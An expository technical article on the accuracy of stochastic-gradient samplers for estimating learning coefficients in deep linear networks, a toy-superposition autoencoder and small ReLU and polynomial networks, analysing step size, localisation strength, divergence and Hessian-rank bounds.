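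The estimator subtracts the loss at the starting point, which they measured on a single batch. One batch is enough because they define the loss as the squared difference between the network's output and the true network's output, so the starting loss is exactly zero. It would not be enough if the targets included the output noise in their statistical model, which has variance 1/4. The loss of a batch of 500 in a network with 1000 outputs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Multiplied by nβ, this becomes an error of about 36,000, or 9 per cent of the coefficient of the ten-matrix network with width 1000 and true rank 300.

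In the first version of the paper, 100 estimation runs on one Nvidia H100 processor took 0.9 hours in the 100K class and 7 hours in the 100M class, or about half a minute and four minutes per network. All the linear-network experiments together took about 1,000 processor hours.

That first version also used different networks. It followed the recipe of Lau and colleagues and specified two details that their paper leaves unclear. A separate coin toss decides whether to reduce the rank of each matrix, and the random weights have variance 2/(rows + columns), which is far below 1 for wide layers. The first version graded every estimate against the global coefficient, which can be lower than the local one for such networks. The later version replaced these networks with special and generic ones, but the ranking of the samplers on large networks stayed much the same. The later version also reversed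 the sign of the relative error, so a positive error in the first version's plots means the estimate is too high.

### The five samplers

All five samplers use the same inverse temperature and the same pull towards the starting point. They differ in how they compute each step from the gradient.

- **SGLD** uses one step size for every parameter. The steepest directions limit how large that step can be, so the chain spreads slowly in the flat ones.
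- **SGLD with RMSProp scaling** (RMSPropSGLD) gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides the step size by the square root of that average, plus a small constant. Parameters with small gradients therefore take larger steps and receive more noise.
- **Adam-like SGLD** (AdamSGLD) uses the same scaling and also replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent gradients, as the Adam optimiser does. It is modelled on *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithms with Adaptive Drifts* (2020), where past gradients add an extra term to the movement of the chain.
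- **Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** (SGHMC) gives the parameters a velocity. The gradient changes the velocity, friction slows it, and random noise restores the energy that friction removes. A chain with a velocity can keep going in one direction for many steps, so it can cross a flat region faster than a random walk.
- **The stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat** (SGNHT) also uses a velocity but adjusts the friction as it runs. Friction rises when the parameters move too fast for the intended temperature and falls when they move too slowly. This is meant to absorb the unknown amount of extra noise from the batches.

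The pseudocode for SGHMC and SGNHT halves the gradient term without adjusting the noise to match. A chain that followed it exactly would, once settled, sample at half the intended inverse temperature and give an estimate of about 2λ. Both samplers gave accurate estimates on small networks, so the halving is more likely a misprint than an error in the experiments.

### Relative error against step size

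Hitchcock and Hoogland plotted the mean relative error at each step size, with the standard deviation as an error bar. Every sampler has some step size at which its mean error is about zero. This by itself is weak evidence of accuracy, because small and large steps give errors of opposite sign, so the mean error has to pass through zero somewhere in between.

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the other three samplers. RMSPropSGLD was also more stable than SGLD on an attention head of a small transformer.

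A mean relative error near zero can also result from large errors that cancel. If a sampler's estimates are 10 per cent too low on 90 networks and 90 per cent too high on another ten, its mean relative error is zero, but the standard deviation is 0.3. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also plotted the mean error against the standard deviation, with one point for each step size. In the three largest classes, the two adaptive samplers best combined a small mean error with a small standard deviation.

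### Diverging runs

For every step size, Hitchcock and Hoogland also recorded the share of runs that diverged, ending in a value the computer cannot represent as a number. At the step size where plain SGLD's mean error is close to zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverge, so the mean covers only the remaining runs. Some of those were probably close to diverging and gave estimates that were too high, which would offset the low estimates from the stable runs. Lowering the step size until no runs diverged would remove the apparent accuracy.

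The plots of mean against standard deviation leave out any step size at which 10 per cent or more of the runs failed. The rule is fairly lenient, since nine of 100 networks can be missing from a plotted point. But the failure rates appear next to the errors, so readers can account for them.

RMSPropSGLD fails abruptly above a certain step size. Its loss trace shows large spikes, and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count by orders of magnitude. Hitchcock and Hoogland count this as an advantage, because the failure is obvious even when the exact value is unknown. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces give no clear sign that the step is too large.

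Checking estimates against the theoretical maximum alone would be a poor way to catch errors in a deep network. For the ten-matrix network with width 1000 and true rank 300, an estimate could be twelve times too high without exceeding the maximum, so the spikes in the loss are a more useful warning.

### Order preservation

Many applications need only the order of the estimates, for example to detect that a network has become more complex during training. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured this with the order preservation rate, the share of all pairs of networks whose estimates are in the same order as their true coefficients. With 100 networks there are 4,950 pairs, and random guessing would get half of them right. A sampler whose estimates are all 30 per cent too low still scores 100 per cent, because an error of the same percentage for every network doesn't change their order.

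On the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD preserved order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also preserved order well at step sizes too small for accurate estimates. At those step sizes the estimates are presumably too low by similar fractions, so their order is mostly right.

A high rate is easy to get on this benchmark because the true coefficients depend mostly on width. For special parameters with width d and a true rank between 0 and d/2, the equal-width formula gives a coefficient between 0.25·d² and 0.47·d². The value of d² varies far more, by a factor of 36 in the 100M class, where the largest width is 6 times the smallest. Ranking the networks by width alone, without any sampling, would put more than 90 per cent of the pairs in the right order in each of the four classes, so a rate of 90 per cent is a poor result here. Comparing checkpoints from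 one training run is harder, because the width stays the same and the differences in λ may be much smaller.

### How the ranking changes with size

On networks of about 3,000 parameters, SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across special and generic parameters together. In the 100K class the two adaptive samplers appeared better than the others, but Hitchcock and Hoogland describe this result as less clear than for larger networks. The adaptive samplers were clearly ahead in the 1M and 10M classes. They were also the best in the 100M class, but by a narrower margin than in the 10M class.

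Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the scale of the problem. Their size classes cannot separate the effects of depth and width, which grow together. The classes also overlap. A network of two 500×500 matrices, with 500,000 parameters, falls within the ranges of all four, so the averages for the 100M class include some networks that are no harder to sample than those in the 100K class.

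### Special and generic parameters

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic parameters in the same class of small networks. For each sampler and each kind of parameter, they picked the step size with the best average accuracy. Only SGHMC needed a different step size for the two kinds. Because they used the exact values to pick the step sizes, the comparison shows each sampler at its best.

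| Sampler | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, large spread | accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | slightly too high | consistently too high, smaller spread |
| AdamSGLD | slightly too high | consistently too high, smaller spread |
| SGHMC | accurate | accurate, smaller spread |
| SGNHT | accurate | accurate, smaller spread |

The estimates of all five samplers varied more at special parameters. The paper is not quite consistent about whether the adaptive samplers overestimate there. According to its text, there is no systematic overestimation, but according to the plot captions, there is a mild one.

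Poor tuning does not explain SGLD's shortfall at special parameters, because a larger step did not improve the estimates much and caused more runs to fail. At generic parameters, SGLD performed about as well as SGHMC and SGNHT.

Hitchcock and Hoogland write that they cannot explain why the adaptive samplers overestimate at generic parameters. Errors in the exact values are probably not the cause, because the formula for generic parameters can err only by being too high, in which case the true overestimate would be even larger. The other three samplers also agree with the formula on the same kind of network.

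One possible cause, which Hitchcock and Hoogland do not discuss, is that their pseudocode for the RMSProp sampler omits a correction term. The sampler's step size depends on where the chain is, and without the correction the chain spends too little time where its steps are large. *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced the sampler, includes the term. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that computing the term in full takes too much computation in high dimensions and that samplers without it converge to a biased distribution.

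*On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (2024) derives the form of that bias. Without the correction, the chain samples from the intended density divided by the factor that scales the step size. This factor is largest where gradients vanish, so the chain visits the bottom of the loss basin too rarely and the average loss is too high.

The one-parameter loss K = a·u² shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the scaling factor is always exactly 1/|gradient|. The gradient is proportional to u, so the chain samples a density proportional to |u|·exp(−t·a·u²) instead of exp(−t·a·u²). The average of t·K is then 1 instead of 1/2, so the estimate is twice the true coefficient. RMSProp actually averages over many past gradients, so the factor changes more slowly and the bias is smaller. If the average were long enough to make the factor constant, the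 bias would vanish.

The missing term would push the estimates in the observed direction, but it does not by itself explain why the excess is so much smaller at special parameters. SGLD's estimates were too low at these parameters. The adaptive chains may also fail to explore the flat directions fully, and the resulting underestimate would offset part of the excess. Testing this would require running RMSPropSGLD with the correction term on the same small networks, which is feasible at 3,000 parameters.

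The answer would matter outside linear networks, where researchers already use this kind of sampler. For example, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses RMSProp-scaled SGLD to estimate learning coefficients for reinforcement-learning agents.

### Other exact tests from 2026

Other recent work with exact coefficients leaves open the gap between small generic networks and large special ones. Cai tested estimators on the one-parameter loss u² and the two-parameter loss u²v², using exact gradients and adding artificial noise only when measuring the loss. This isolates the effect of noisy loss measurements. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues computed exact local coefficients for polynomial networks that reuse the same weights, so they have only two parameters at any depth. A tester could use these networks to measure how a sampler's error changes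 with depth while the parameter count stays fixed, which is not possible with the linear benchmark.

*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* uses low-rank linear models whose marginal likelihood has a closed form. It measures the error of the Bayesian information criterion and the related Laplace approximation, which both count every parameter as if the model were regular. Their error in the log marginal likelihood is (d/2 − λ)·log n to leading order, where d is the number of parameters. The paper does not test samplers that estimate degeneracy.

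### Is the estimate accurate when small and too low when large?

The 2025 results partly support the common summary that sampled estimates are accurate for small networks and too low for large ones, but only for plain SGLD.

SGLD is accurate on small networks at generic parameters. At special parameters its estimates are too low on networks of the same size, so its accuracy on small networks depends on how degenerate the parameter is. All the large networks in the benchmark have special parameters, so the benchmark does not test SGLD on large networks at generic parameters. On the large networks, SGLD's estimates are too low when the step size is small enough for the chains to be stable. With a larger step the mean error reaches zero, but many chains diverge.

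The summary does not describe RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD. Their estimates are too high at generic parameters of small networks, but at special parameters of large networks their mean error is near zero over a fairly wide range of step sizes. An overestimate at generic parameters of large networks would be consistent with these results, but nobody has tested for it.

For SGHMC and SGNHT, the first half of the summary holds at both kinds of parameter. On larger networks they perform worse than the adaptive samplers, but each has a step size at which its mean error is about zero. Whether their estimates on these networks are too low depends on the step size, which a researcher without exact values would have to choose without being able to check the error.

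## Why the estimates err, and how the error depends on size

At special parameters, plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient, and increasing the step size mostly made more chains fail. A calculation for a single direction in parameter space explains much of this. Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, the directions are independent, and the estimate is the sum of their contributions.

### One curved direction

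Let u be the distance from w* along one direction, and let the loss rise as (h/2)·u², where h is the curvature. The loss and the localising pull together draw u back towards zero with strength a = nβh + γ. One SGLD step is then

u ← (1 − ηa/2)·u + Gaussian noise of variance η

Each step multiplies the variance of u by (1 − ηa/2)² and adds η. The chain starts at w*, where the variance is zero, so after T steps the variance is

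[1 − (1 − ηa/2)^(2T)] / [a·(1 − ηa/4)]

The estimator multiplies the average loss, which is h/2 times this variance, by nβ. The direction therefore contributes

½ · [nβh/a] · [1/(1 − ηa/4)] · [1 − (1 − ηa/2)^(2T)]

The exact contribution is ½, so each bracket is an error factor that should equal 1:

- **Pull.** The factor nβh/a is always below 1 and falls as γ grows. At γ = nβh it halves the contribution.
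- **Step size.** The factor 1/(1 − ηa/4) is always above 1. It reaches 2 at ηa = 2 and becomes infinite at ηa = 4. Beyond that point, each step throws u past zero to a point farther out than before, and the chain diverges.
- **Chain length.** The last factor rises from 0 towards 1. It reaches about 63 per cent after 1/(ηa) steps and 95 per cent after three times as many.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives this formula for a fully settled chain with tiny steps, where only the pull factor remains. Summed over all directions, that result is half of what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

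For the loss u², Cai used the step-size factor to calculate an estimate of 0.526 at ηa/4 = 0.05, and Cai's simulated chains averaged 0.528. At ηa/4 = 0.10, the calculated value was 0.556 and the simulated average was 0.555. Imai's variance estimator contains the square of this factor, so a large step distorts it more. Its predicted value at ηa/4 = 0.10 is 0.617, and Cai measured 0.631. A variance estimate well above the mean-based one is therefore a sign that the step is too large, and this check doesn't require knowing the exact value.

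### What the settings for the largest networks allow

For linear networks of about 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2×10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps, γ = 1 and an nβ of about 72,400. The next table shows values calculated from the formula for these settings, not measured values, averaged over the last 10 per cent of the chain.

| Curvature h | Contribution (exact value 0.5) |
|---|---|
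| 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 |
| above about 2,800 | diverges |

The sampler has not settled by the end of the burn-in in directions with a curvature below about 0.015, and it diverges in directions with a curvature above about 2,800. For curvatures between roughly 0.05 and 130, each direction's contribution to the estimate is within 5 per cent of the exact value.

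The ratio between the two outer limits is four times the number of burn-in steps, here 180,000, so only a longer chain widens the range. A smaller step size raises both limits by the same factor, so directions that would have diverged become stable while others no longer settle in time. Tuning the step size therefore cannot fix the estimates for a network whose curvatures span too many orders of magnitude.

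Lowering nβ also raises both limits, which leaves room for a larger step. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes such a procedure for a small transformer. It first raises nβ towards its theoretical value as far as the chains remain stable, then raises the step size to shorten the chains. The final settings were nβ = 30, a step size of 5×10⁻⁵ and 4,000 steps, 2,500 of them burn-in. By the formula, the chains diverge above a curvature of about 2,700, almost the same limit as for the linear networks. In a flat direction, however, the samples spread by about 0.4 per parameter, compared with 0.03 for the linear networks. The average loss is also higher, which puts the sampling farther from the limit that defines λ.

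### What holds the samples near w*

At the settings for the largest networks, the samples stay near w* because the chain is short, and the pull of γ = 1 has little effect. That pull would need about 50 million steps to balance the noise, while the short chain confines the samples roughly as much as a pull of strength 1/(ηT) = 1,000 would.

A spread of 0.03 per weight is large in a wide network. In the ten-matrix network with width 1000 and true rank 300, at a special parameter, each matrix has 300 ones and zeros elsewhere before the random change of basis, so its root-mean-square weight is 0.017. Independent noise of 0.03 in every weight is almost twice as large. The noise matrix stretches some directions by a factor of about 2, while the original matrices stretch none by a factor of more than 1.

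Ji and colleagues report something similar for Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Under standard localisation, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the localisation. In the formula, γ then exceeds nβh in nearly every direction, so the estimate is small and proportional to nβ/γ.

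Degenerate directions are far more sensitive than curved ones to γ, the strength of the pull. Cai derived an exact expression for the average of u²v² under a Gaussian pull centred at the origin. At nβ = 72,400, the estimate settles at 0.425 for γ = 1, 0.386 for γ = 10 and 0.278 for γ = 100, while λ is 0.5. For the loss u², a pull of γ = 100 lowers the contribution by less than 0.1 per cent. A strong pull would therefore not produce its usual warning sign here, a low estimate where curvature dominates.

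*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a log-linear relation between γ and the estimate for one trained model, at several step sizes. If the curvatures are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in γ suppresses the same number of directions, so the one-direction formula gives an estimate that falls linearly with log γ. According to the paper, a very small step can freeze the chain and give an estimate near zero, as happens at the lower end of the chain-length factor.

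### How width and depth limit the step

The calculation so far assumes exact gradients. With noise-free targets, the gradient noise from batches is zero at w* but grows with the distance from it, which makes the chain less stable. Consider a single weight matrix with p independent inputs of mean zero, and batches of b examples. The average squared batch gradient exceeds the square of the average gradient by a factor of about 1 + p/b, so the step-size factor becomes

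1 / [1 − (1 + p/b)·ηa/4]

and the chain diverges at ηa = 4/(1 + p/b). Lau and colleagues and Hitchcock and Hoogland both used batches of 500 at every size. For 50 inputs, the correction is 10 per cent. For 3,000 inputs it is sevenfold, and the largest stable curvature at the settings above falls from about 2,800 to about 400.

Depth makes the loss steeper as well. Suppose that the inputs are uniform between −10 and 10, as in the tests by Lau and colleagues, and that the loss is the summed squared error. At a special parameter before the change of basis, the loss has two nonzero curvatures:

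- For the r² entries of the product that connect used inputs to used outputs, all N matrices can change the entry, and the curvature is about 67·N.
- For the 2r(d − r) entries that connect a used unit to an unused one, only the first or the last matrix can change the entry, and the curvature is about 67.

With ten matrices, the largest curvature is 670. At a step size of 2×10⁻⁸, each direction with that curvature contributes 0.66 to the estimate instead of 0.5, even with exact gradients. With about 41 matrices, the chain diverges at the same step size. The benchmark's random change of basis spreads the curvatures out, making the largest ones larger.

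The largest stable step size therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, and in proportion to b/p once the width is well above the batch size. This agrees with Lau and colleagues, who had to use a step size 25 times smaller for their largest networks than for their smallest. It also fits the many missing runs in their largest class, where they used one step size for every network, so the deepest and widest networks would fail first.

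### Directions without curvature

At a special parameter, the loss has curvature only along the r² + 2r(d − r) entries above. They contribute r(2d − r)/2 to λ, the part that comes from fitting the true function. The rest of λ comes from the d − r spare units in each layer, which the true function does not use. The loss depends on the weights between spare units only through the product of N square blocks, so as those weights change it rises as the 2N-th power of the distance from w*.

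If the samples stay close enough to w*, this part of the loss stays negligible and the estimate reflects only the curvature. In the ten-matrix example, the estimate would be 255,000 instead of 389,750, which is 35 per cent too low. The samples stay this close when the width times the step size η times the number of steps is well below 1. With η = 10⁻⁹ and 50,000 steps, this product is 0.05, so the condition holds.

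A chain in this state looks settled. At 10⁻⁹ the curved directions level off within about a thousand steps, and the loss then stays flat for the rest of the run. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss trace is truly flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a large underestimate. Here there would be no visible slope, because until the spare weights have spread far enough, their effect on nβ times the loss is less than 1, while the fluctuations of the curved directions are about 500.

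How long this false plateau lasts depends strongly on depth. If the spare weights spread freely, their share of the estimate after T steps is on average

nβ · s² · (d − r) · [(d − r)·ηT]^N

where s² is the variance of one input coordinate, here 33. Setting this equal to the exact share shows when the spare weights begin to count. For width 1000 and true rank 300, it happens when width times η times steps reaches about 0.015 for two matrices and about 0.6 for ten. At a step size of 2×10⁻⁸ that is about 750 steps and about 28,000 steps. By then the ten-matrix chain has moved far from w*, so the second figure is rough. Depth works against the sampler twice, since a deep network needs a smaller step and its spare weights must also spread farther.

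Width and parameter count hardly affect the size of the shortfall in this limit. It depends on the ratio of the true rank to the width, and slightly on N. For ten matrices:

| True rank / width | Shortfall if only curvature counts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 49% |
| 0.3 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 15% |

Hitchcock and Hoogland draw the rank of special parameters uniformly between zero and half the width, so the average shortfall would be a little under one half. The shortfall would also vary a great deal between networks, which adds to the standard deviation even if every chain behaves identically. These are calculated values for chains with very small steps. The reported errors are in the same direction, as SGLD's estimates on large networks are too low wherever its chains are stable.

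The difference between special and generic parameters fits this explanation too. Consider two 50×50 matrices and a true function of rank 12. The local coefficient is 1069.5 both where the two matrices have rank 12 and where they have rank 25. Curvature accounts for 528 of this, about half, at the rank-12 parameter, and for 937.5, or 88 per cent, at the rank-25 parameter, which is typical of those the random recipe for generic parameters produces. A chain that explores the spare directions poorly therefore misses much more of the coefficient at the special parameter than at the generic one, the pattern Hitchcock and Hoogland found for SGLD. A larger step does not help much, because the steepest direction reaches the stability limit while the spare weights are still spreading.

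RMSProp scaling can set a suitable overall step size for each weight matrix and reduce it when the gradients grow, which would explain why one base step size suits networks of very different depth and width. In this benchmark, the scaling presumably does not work by distinguishing flat directions from steep ones, because the random change of basis mixes both into every weight, so all weights in a matrix have gradients of similar size.

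### A degenerate loss at different step sizes

Cai's experiments with u²v² show how these errors combine when there is no closed formula. The chains used exact gradients, ran for 100,000 steps and started slightly away from the minimum, at u = v = 0.2. The exact settled values are 0.430 for the mean-based estimate and 0.425 for the variance estimate. Each entry is the mean of five runs.

| η × nβ | Mean-based estimate | Variance estimate |
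|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 3.31 | 4.06 |
| 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.07 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 9.45 |

At the smallest step size, the estimate is too high because the chain had not yet come down from its starting point, where nβ times the loss is 16. A short chain gives a low value only if it starts at the minimum. From a step size of 0.002 upwards, the mean-based estimate rises steadily, passing the correct settled value between 0.1 and 0.2 and λ = 0.5 between 0.2 and 1.

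A tester who knew only that λ is 0.5 would choose a step size near 1, because the estimate there is 0.52. In this example, the step-size error cancels the finite-temperature shortfall, which comes from the multiplicity of 2. The variance estimate of 3.07 at the same step size shows that the chain is unstable.

### Bounds from the Hessian

A chain that measures only curvature returns half the rank of the Hessian, which Muta and Imaizumi proved is a lower bound on λ.

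Ji and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for a part of a network if the matrix of first derivatives of the model's predictions with respect to the parameters has the same rank throughout a neighbourhood of the point. For two 2×2 matrices whose product is zero, this condition holds where one matrix is zero and the other is invertible, because the rank is 4 there and nearby, and λ = 2. Where both matrices have rank one, the rank is 3 at the point but 4 at nearby points where one matrix is invertible. The condition fails there, yet the bound is still exact, since λ = 3/2. The condition also fails at the benchmark's special parameters with spare units, where the bound is too low.

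There is also an upper bound. Let R be the Hessian rank and D the number of parameters. Split the parameters into R curved coordinates x and D − R flat coordinates z. At a minimum the loss has no term of third order in z alone, since such a term would make the loss negative on one side. The remaining terms are small enough that, near the minimum, the loss is at most a constant times |x|² + |z|⁴. A larger loss cannot have a smaller coefficient, so λ is at most the coefficient of this sum:

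R/2 ≤ λ ≤ R/2 + (D − R)/4

For two 2×2 zero matrices, R = 0 and D = 8, so the bounds are 0 and 2, and the exact value is 3/2. For the ten-matrix network at a special parameter, the bounds are 255,000 and 2,627,500, and the exact value is 389,750. The upper bound is nearly seven times the exact value because it is calculated as if the loss rose as the fourth power along every flat direction, while most directions in a deep network are much flatter or do not change the loss at all.

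The lower bound is therefore more useful for checking a sampler. An estimate below half the Hessian rank is certainly too low. An estimate equal to half the rank may be correct, as it is at many generic parameters, or the chain may not yet have spread into the degenerate directions.

### Why the convergence theorems do not help

The usual convergence proofs for SGLD do not cover deep linear networks because the gradient grows too fast. Hitchcock and Hoogland examine two conditions that such proofs use, both of which limit the gradient of the log density, ∇log π.

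The first condition asks for a function G ≥ 1 with bounded second derivatives and a constant C such that

‖∇G(w)‖² + ‖∇log π(w)‖² ≤ C·G(w) for every w

Bounded second derivatives allow G to grow at most as the square of the distance, so ∇log π can grow at most linearly. The other common condition, that ∇log π is Lipschitz (its values at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between them), also limits ∇log π to at most linear growth.

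In a network of N weight matrices, every entry of the product matrix is a polynomial of degree N in the weights. The squared error therefore has degree 2N, because its highest-degree terms do not cancel, with probability one, if the inputs have a continuous distribution. Its gradient has degree 2N − 1, so both conditions hold only for N = 1, which is ordinary linear regression. The Gaussian pull adds only a linear term to the gradient, so it does not change this.

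Hitchcock and Hoogland cite examples in which uncorrected Langevin sampling diverges at any step size. They also cite a 2011 theorem by Martin Hutzenthaler, Arnulf Jentzen and Peter Kloeden about gradients that grow faster than linearly. The averages in that theorem diverge because of extremely rare, enormous excursions, so the theorem does not imply that a typical run of 50,000 steps fails.

For the loss u⁴, with a step size of 2×10⁻⁸ and an nβ of 72,400, a step overshoots to a point farther from zero only if u is above about 26. Settled samples have a typical u of about 0.04, and the noise in one step is about 0.00014, so the chain will not reach 26 in any practical run. For u²⁰, the highest power in a ten-matrix network, the threshold is about 1.3 and the typical value about 0.5. This margin is much narrower, although one parameter alone would still not cross the threshold. With millions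 of weights spreading at once, products of ten noisy matrices can become large. The loss then grows steeper as the chain moves away from w*, so a step size that was stable at the start can become too large later in the run.

A convergence proof for a bounded region would avoid the growth problem, but Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that it would not cover their experiments, because a Gaussian pull does not confine the chain to such a region. Some versions of Langevin sampling are modified to handle steep gradients. The tamed Langevin algorithm, for example, limits the size of its steps where the gradient is large. None of the five samplers in the 2025 benchmark is of this kind.

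## Checks outside linear networks, 2023 to 2026

A linear network has no activation functions, so accurate SGLD estimates on one do not show that SGLD is accurate on an ordinary neural network. Few tests exist for nonlinear models, and those tests use small models.

### Polygons in an 18-parameter autoencoder

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared SGLD estimates with exact values in a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its six inputs after compressing them into two hidden units. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2×6 matrix, b contains six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Only one input is nonzero at a time.

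Each column of W is a vector in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons of these vectors are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the 6-gon, all six vectors have the same length. In the 5-gon, five vectors form a pentagon, and the sixth has length zero and a negative bias. The 5⁺-gon is the same except that the sixth bias is 1/12.

Each exact coefficient is half the number of directions with curvature. Rotating all the arrows together does not change the function, so at most 17 of the 18 directions can have curvature. All 17 do at the 6-gon and the 5⁺-gon, which gives λ = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and gives λ = 7.

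The estimates used 5,000 examples, γ = 0.1 and ten chains of 10,000 steps at each point. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the chains that were kept.

| Critical point | Exact λ | Estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 7.71 (0.85) | −0.10 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.91 (1.27) | −0.17 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.03 (0.59) | −0.06 |

All three estimates are too high. If at least six of the ten chains survived at each point, each estimate is at least two standard errors above the exact value. The loss near these points is a sum of squares, so the test covers only the contribution of curvature to λ, which is the easiest part to sample.

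Chain selection may have contributed to the excess. Chen and colleagues discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point, and chose the step size by hand so that most chains passed. A chain that reaches a lower loss gives a low or negative estimate, so discarding it raises the average. In the linear-network tests, dropping diverged chains lowered the average.

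A chain can escape from the 5-gon, for example, through its sixth bias. This bias has no effect on the loss while it is negative, so the sampler moves it at random. Once it turns positive, the loss starts to fall, by up to 0.007, towards the 5⁺-gon. An estimate of 7.7 corresponds to an average rise in loss of about 0.013. This is larger than the drop from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, so the volume law for a single point may not describe the samples well.

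The model has 15 other known families of critical points, all based on squares. Chen and colleagues also estimated the coefficients at these points, getting values between 0 and 6.2, but had no exact values to compare them with. The ReLU function makes the loss non-analytic at these points, so no single power series describes it nearby. For the version with four inputs, they found four different values for the coefficient at the plain square, from 4 to 5.5, depending on the direction of approach. Watanabe's theory assumes an analytic loss, so a test on ReLU networks can have a clear reference value at only some points.

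A separate experiment tested the exact values without estimating any coefficient. The theory predicts that the Bayesian posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 600 examples, because the 6-gon has a lower loss but a higher coefficient. Sampling with the No-U-Turn sampler showed the change between 600 and 700 examples. The prediction also depends on the losses and on constant terms, so the experiment only indirectly checks the difference of 1.5 between the two coefficients.

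### Two samplers on a ReLU network

Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA, which takes the same kind of step but uses the full gradient and then accepts or rejects each step. The network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and ten outputs. They drew its true parameters at random and used the resulting network to generate targets without noise. Dataset sizes ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n, and SGLD used batches of 32.

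The two estimates agreed closely at every dataset size, so SGLD's batch noise and lack of an accept-or-reject test made little difference at these settings. SGLD also needed far less computation on the larger datasets.

Agreement between the two samplers does not rule out an error they share. They started at the same parameter, aimed at the same tempered posterior and took steps of the same size. If the weights had too little time to spread into degenerate directions, both estimates would be too low by about the same amount. MALA's accept-or-reject test corrects each step but does not make the chain explore faster. When the step is small, MALA accepts almost every move, and the two algorithms then differ only in their batches. As in the linear-network tests, noise-free targets also made sampling easier for SGLD.

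A partial check against theory would be possible for this network. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The 40 hidden units therefore give at least 40 flat directions, and λ can be at most half the number of remaining parameters. This limit is 380 without biases and 405 with them. An estimate above it would be too high, but one below it could still be wrong.

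### Rescaling two layers

Furman and Lau tested whether the estimate changes when a small ReLU network is rescaled. They divided the weights and biases of one layer by a number α and multiplied the weights of the next layer by α. This kind of rescaling does not change the exact coefficient, but it does change many measures based on the Hessian. The estimate also stayed the same, up to statistical error, as they varied α over eight orders of magnitude.

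Plain SGLD would not pass this test with a practical step size. Dividing a layer by α multiplies the curvature in its weights by α², so for α = 10,000 the largest stable step would be up to 100 million times smaller. Furman and Lau avoided this by giving each layer its own step size, set by hand from the known value of α. The step size has to shrink by a factor of α² in the rescaled layer and grow by the same factor in the next layer. The paper has these two changes the other way round, which is probably a misprint because it would make the problem worse.

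With the right factors, the loss gradient and the noise move the rescaled network exactly as they would move the original, only in different units. Apart from rounding, only the pull towards the starting point can break this match, because it depends on distance in the rescaled weights. At a step size of 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1, a pull of fixed strength would make the chain diverge for α above about 600, so Furman and Lau presumably used a weaker pull or rescaled it too.

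The experiment therefore checks whether the method gives consistent estimates across α when the sampler already has the right step sizes. It does not measure accuracy, because estimates that were 30 per cent too low at every α would also pass. In a trained network nobody knows the right step-size factors, and Furman and Lau point out that the sampler would have to learn them as it runs. RMSProp scaling attempts this, but it overestimated the coefficient at generic parameters of small linear networks.

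### Nonlinear networks with two parameters

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared SGLD estimates with exact values from their algorithm for polynomial losses in two variables. Their networks use the same 2×2 weight matrix at every layer, with entries θ1 + θ2, θ1², θ1² and θ2², and raise each hidden value to a power r. The true parameter is θ1 = θ2 = 0, where the output is zero. All the exact values they computed fit the formula 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)), where L is the depth.

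They ran five chains of 10,000 steps for each network, with γ = 1 and a step size of 10⁻⁵. For r = 2 the results were:

| Depth | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | +0.38 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | +0.65 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | +0.72 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | +0.75 |

For r = 3 and r = 4, the estimates were also too low in every case with an exact value, by 38 to 63 per cent at depths of two or more. SGLD failed numerically on the three largest networks, for which the exact algorithm did not finish within an hour.

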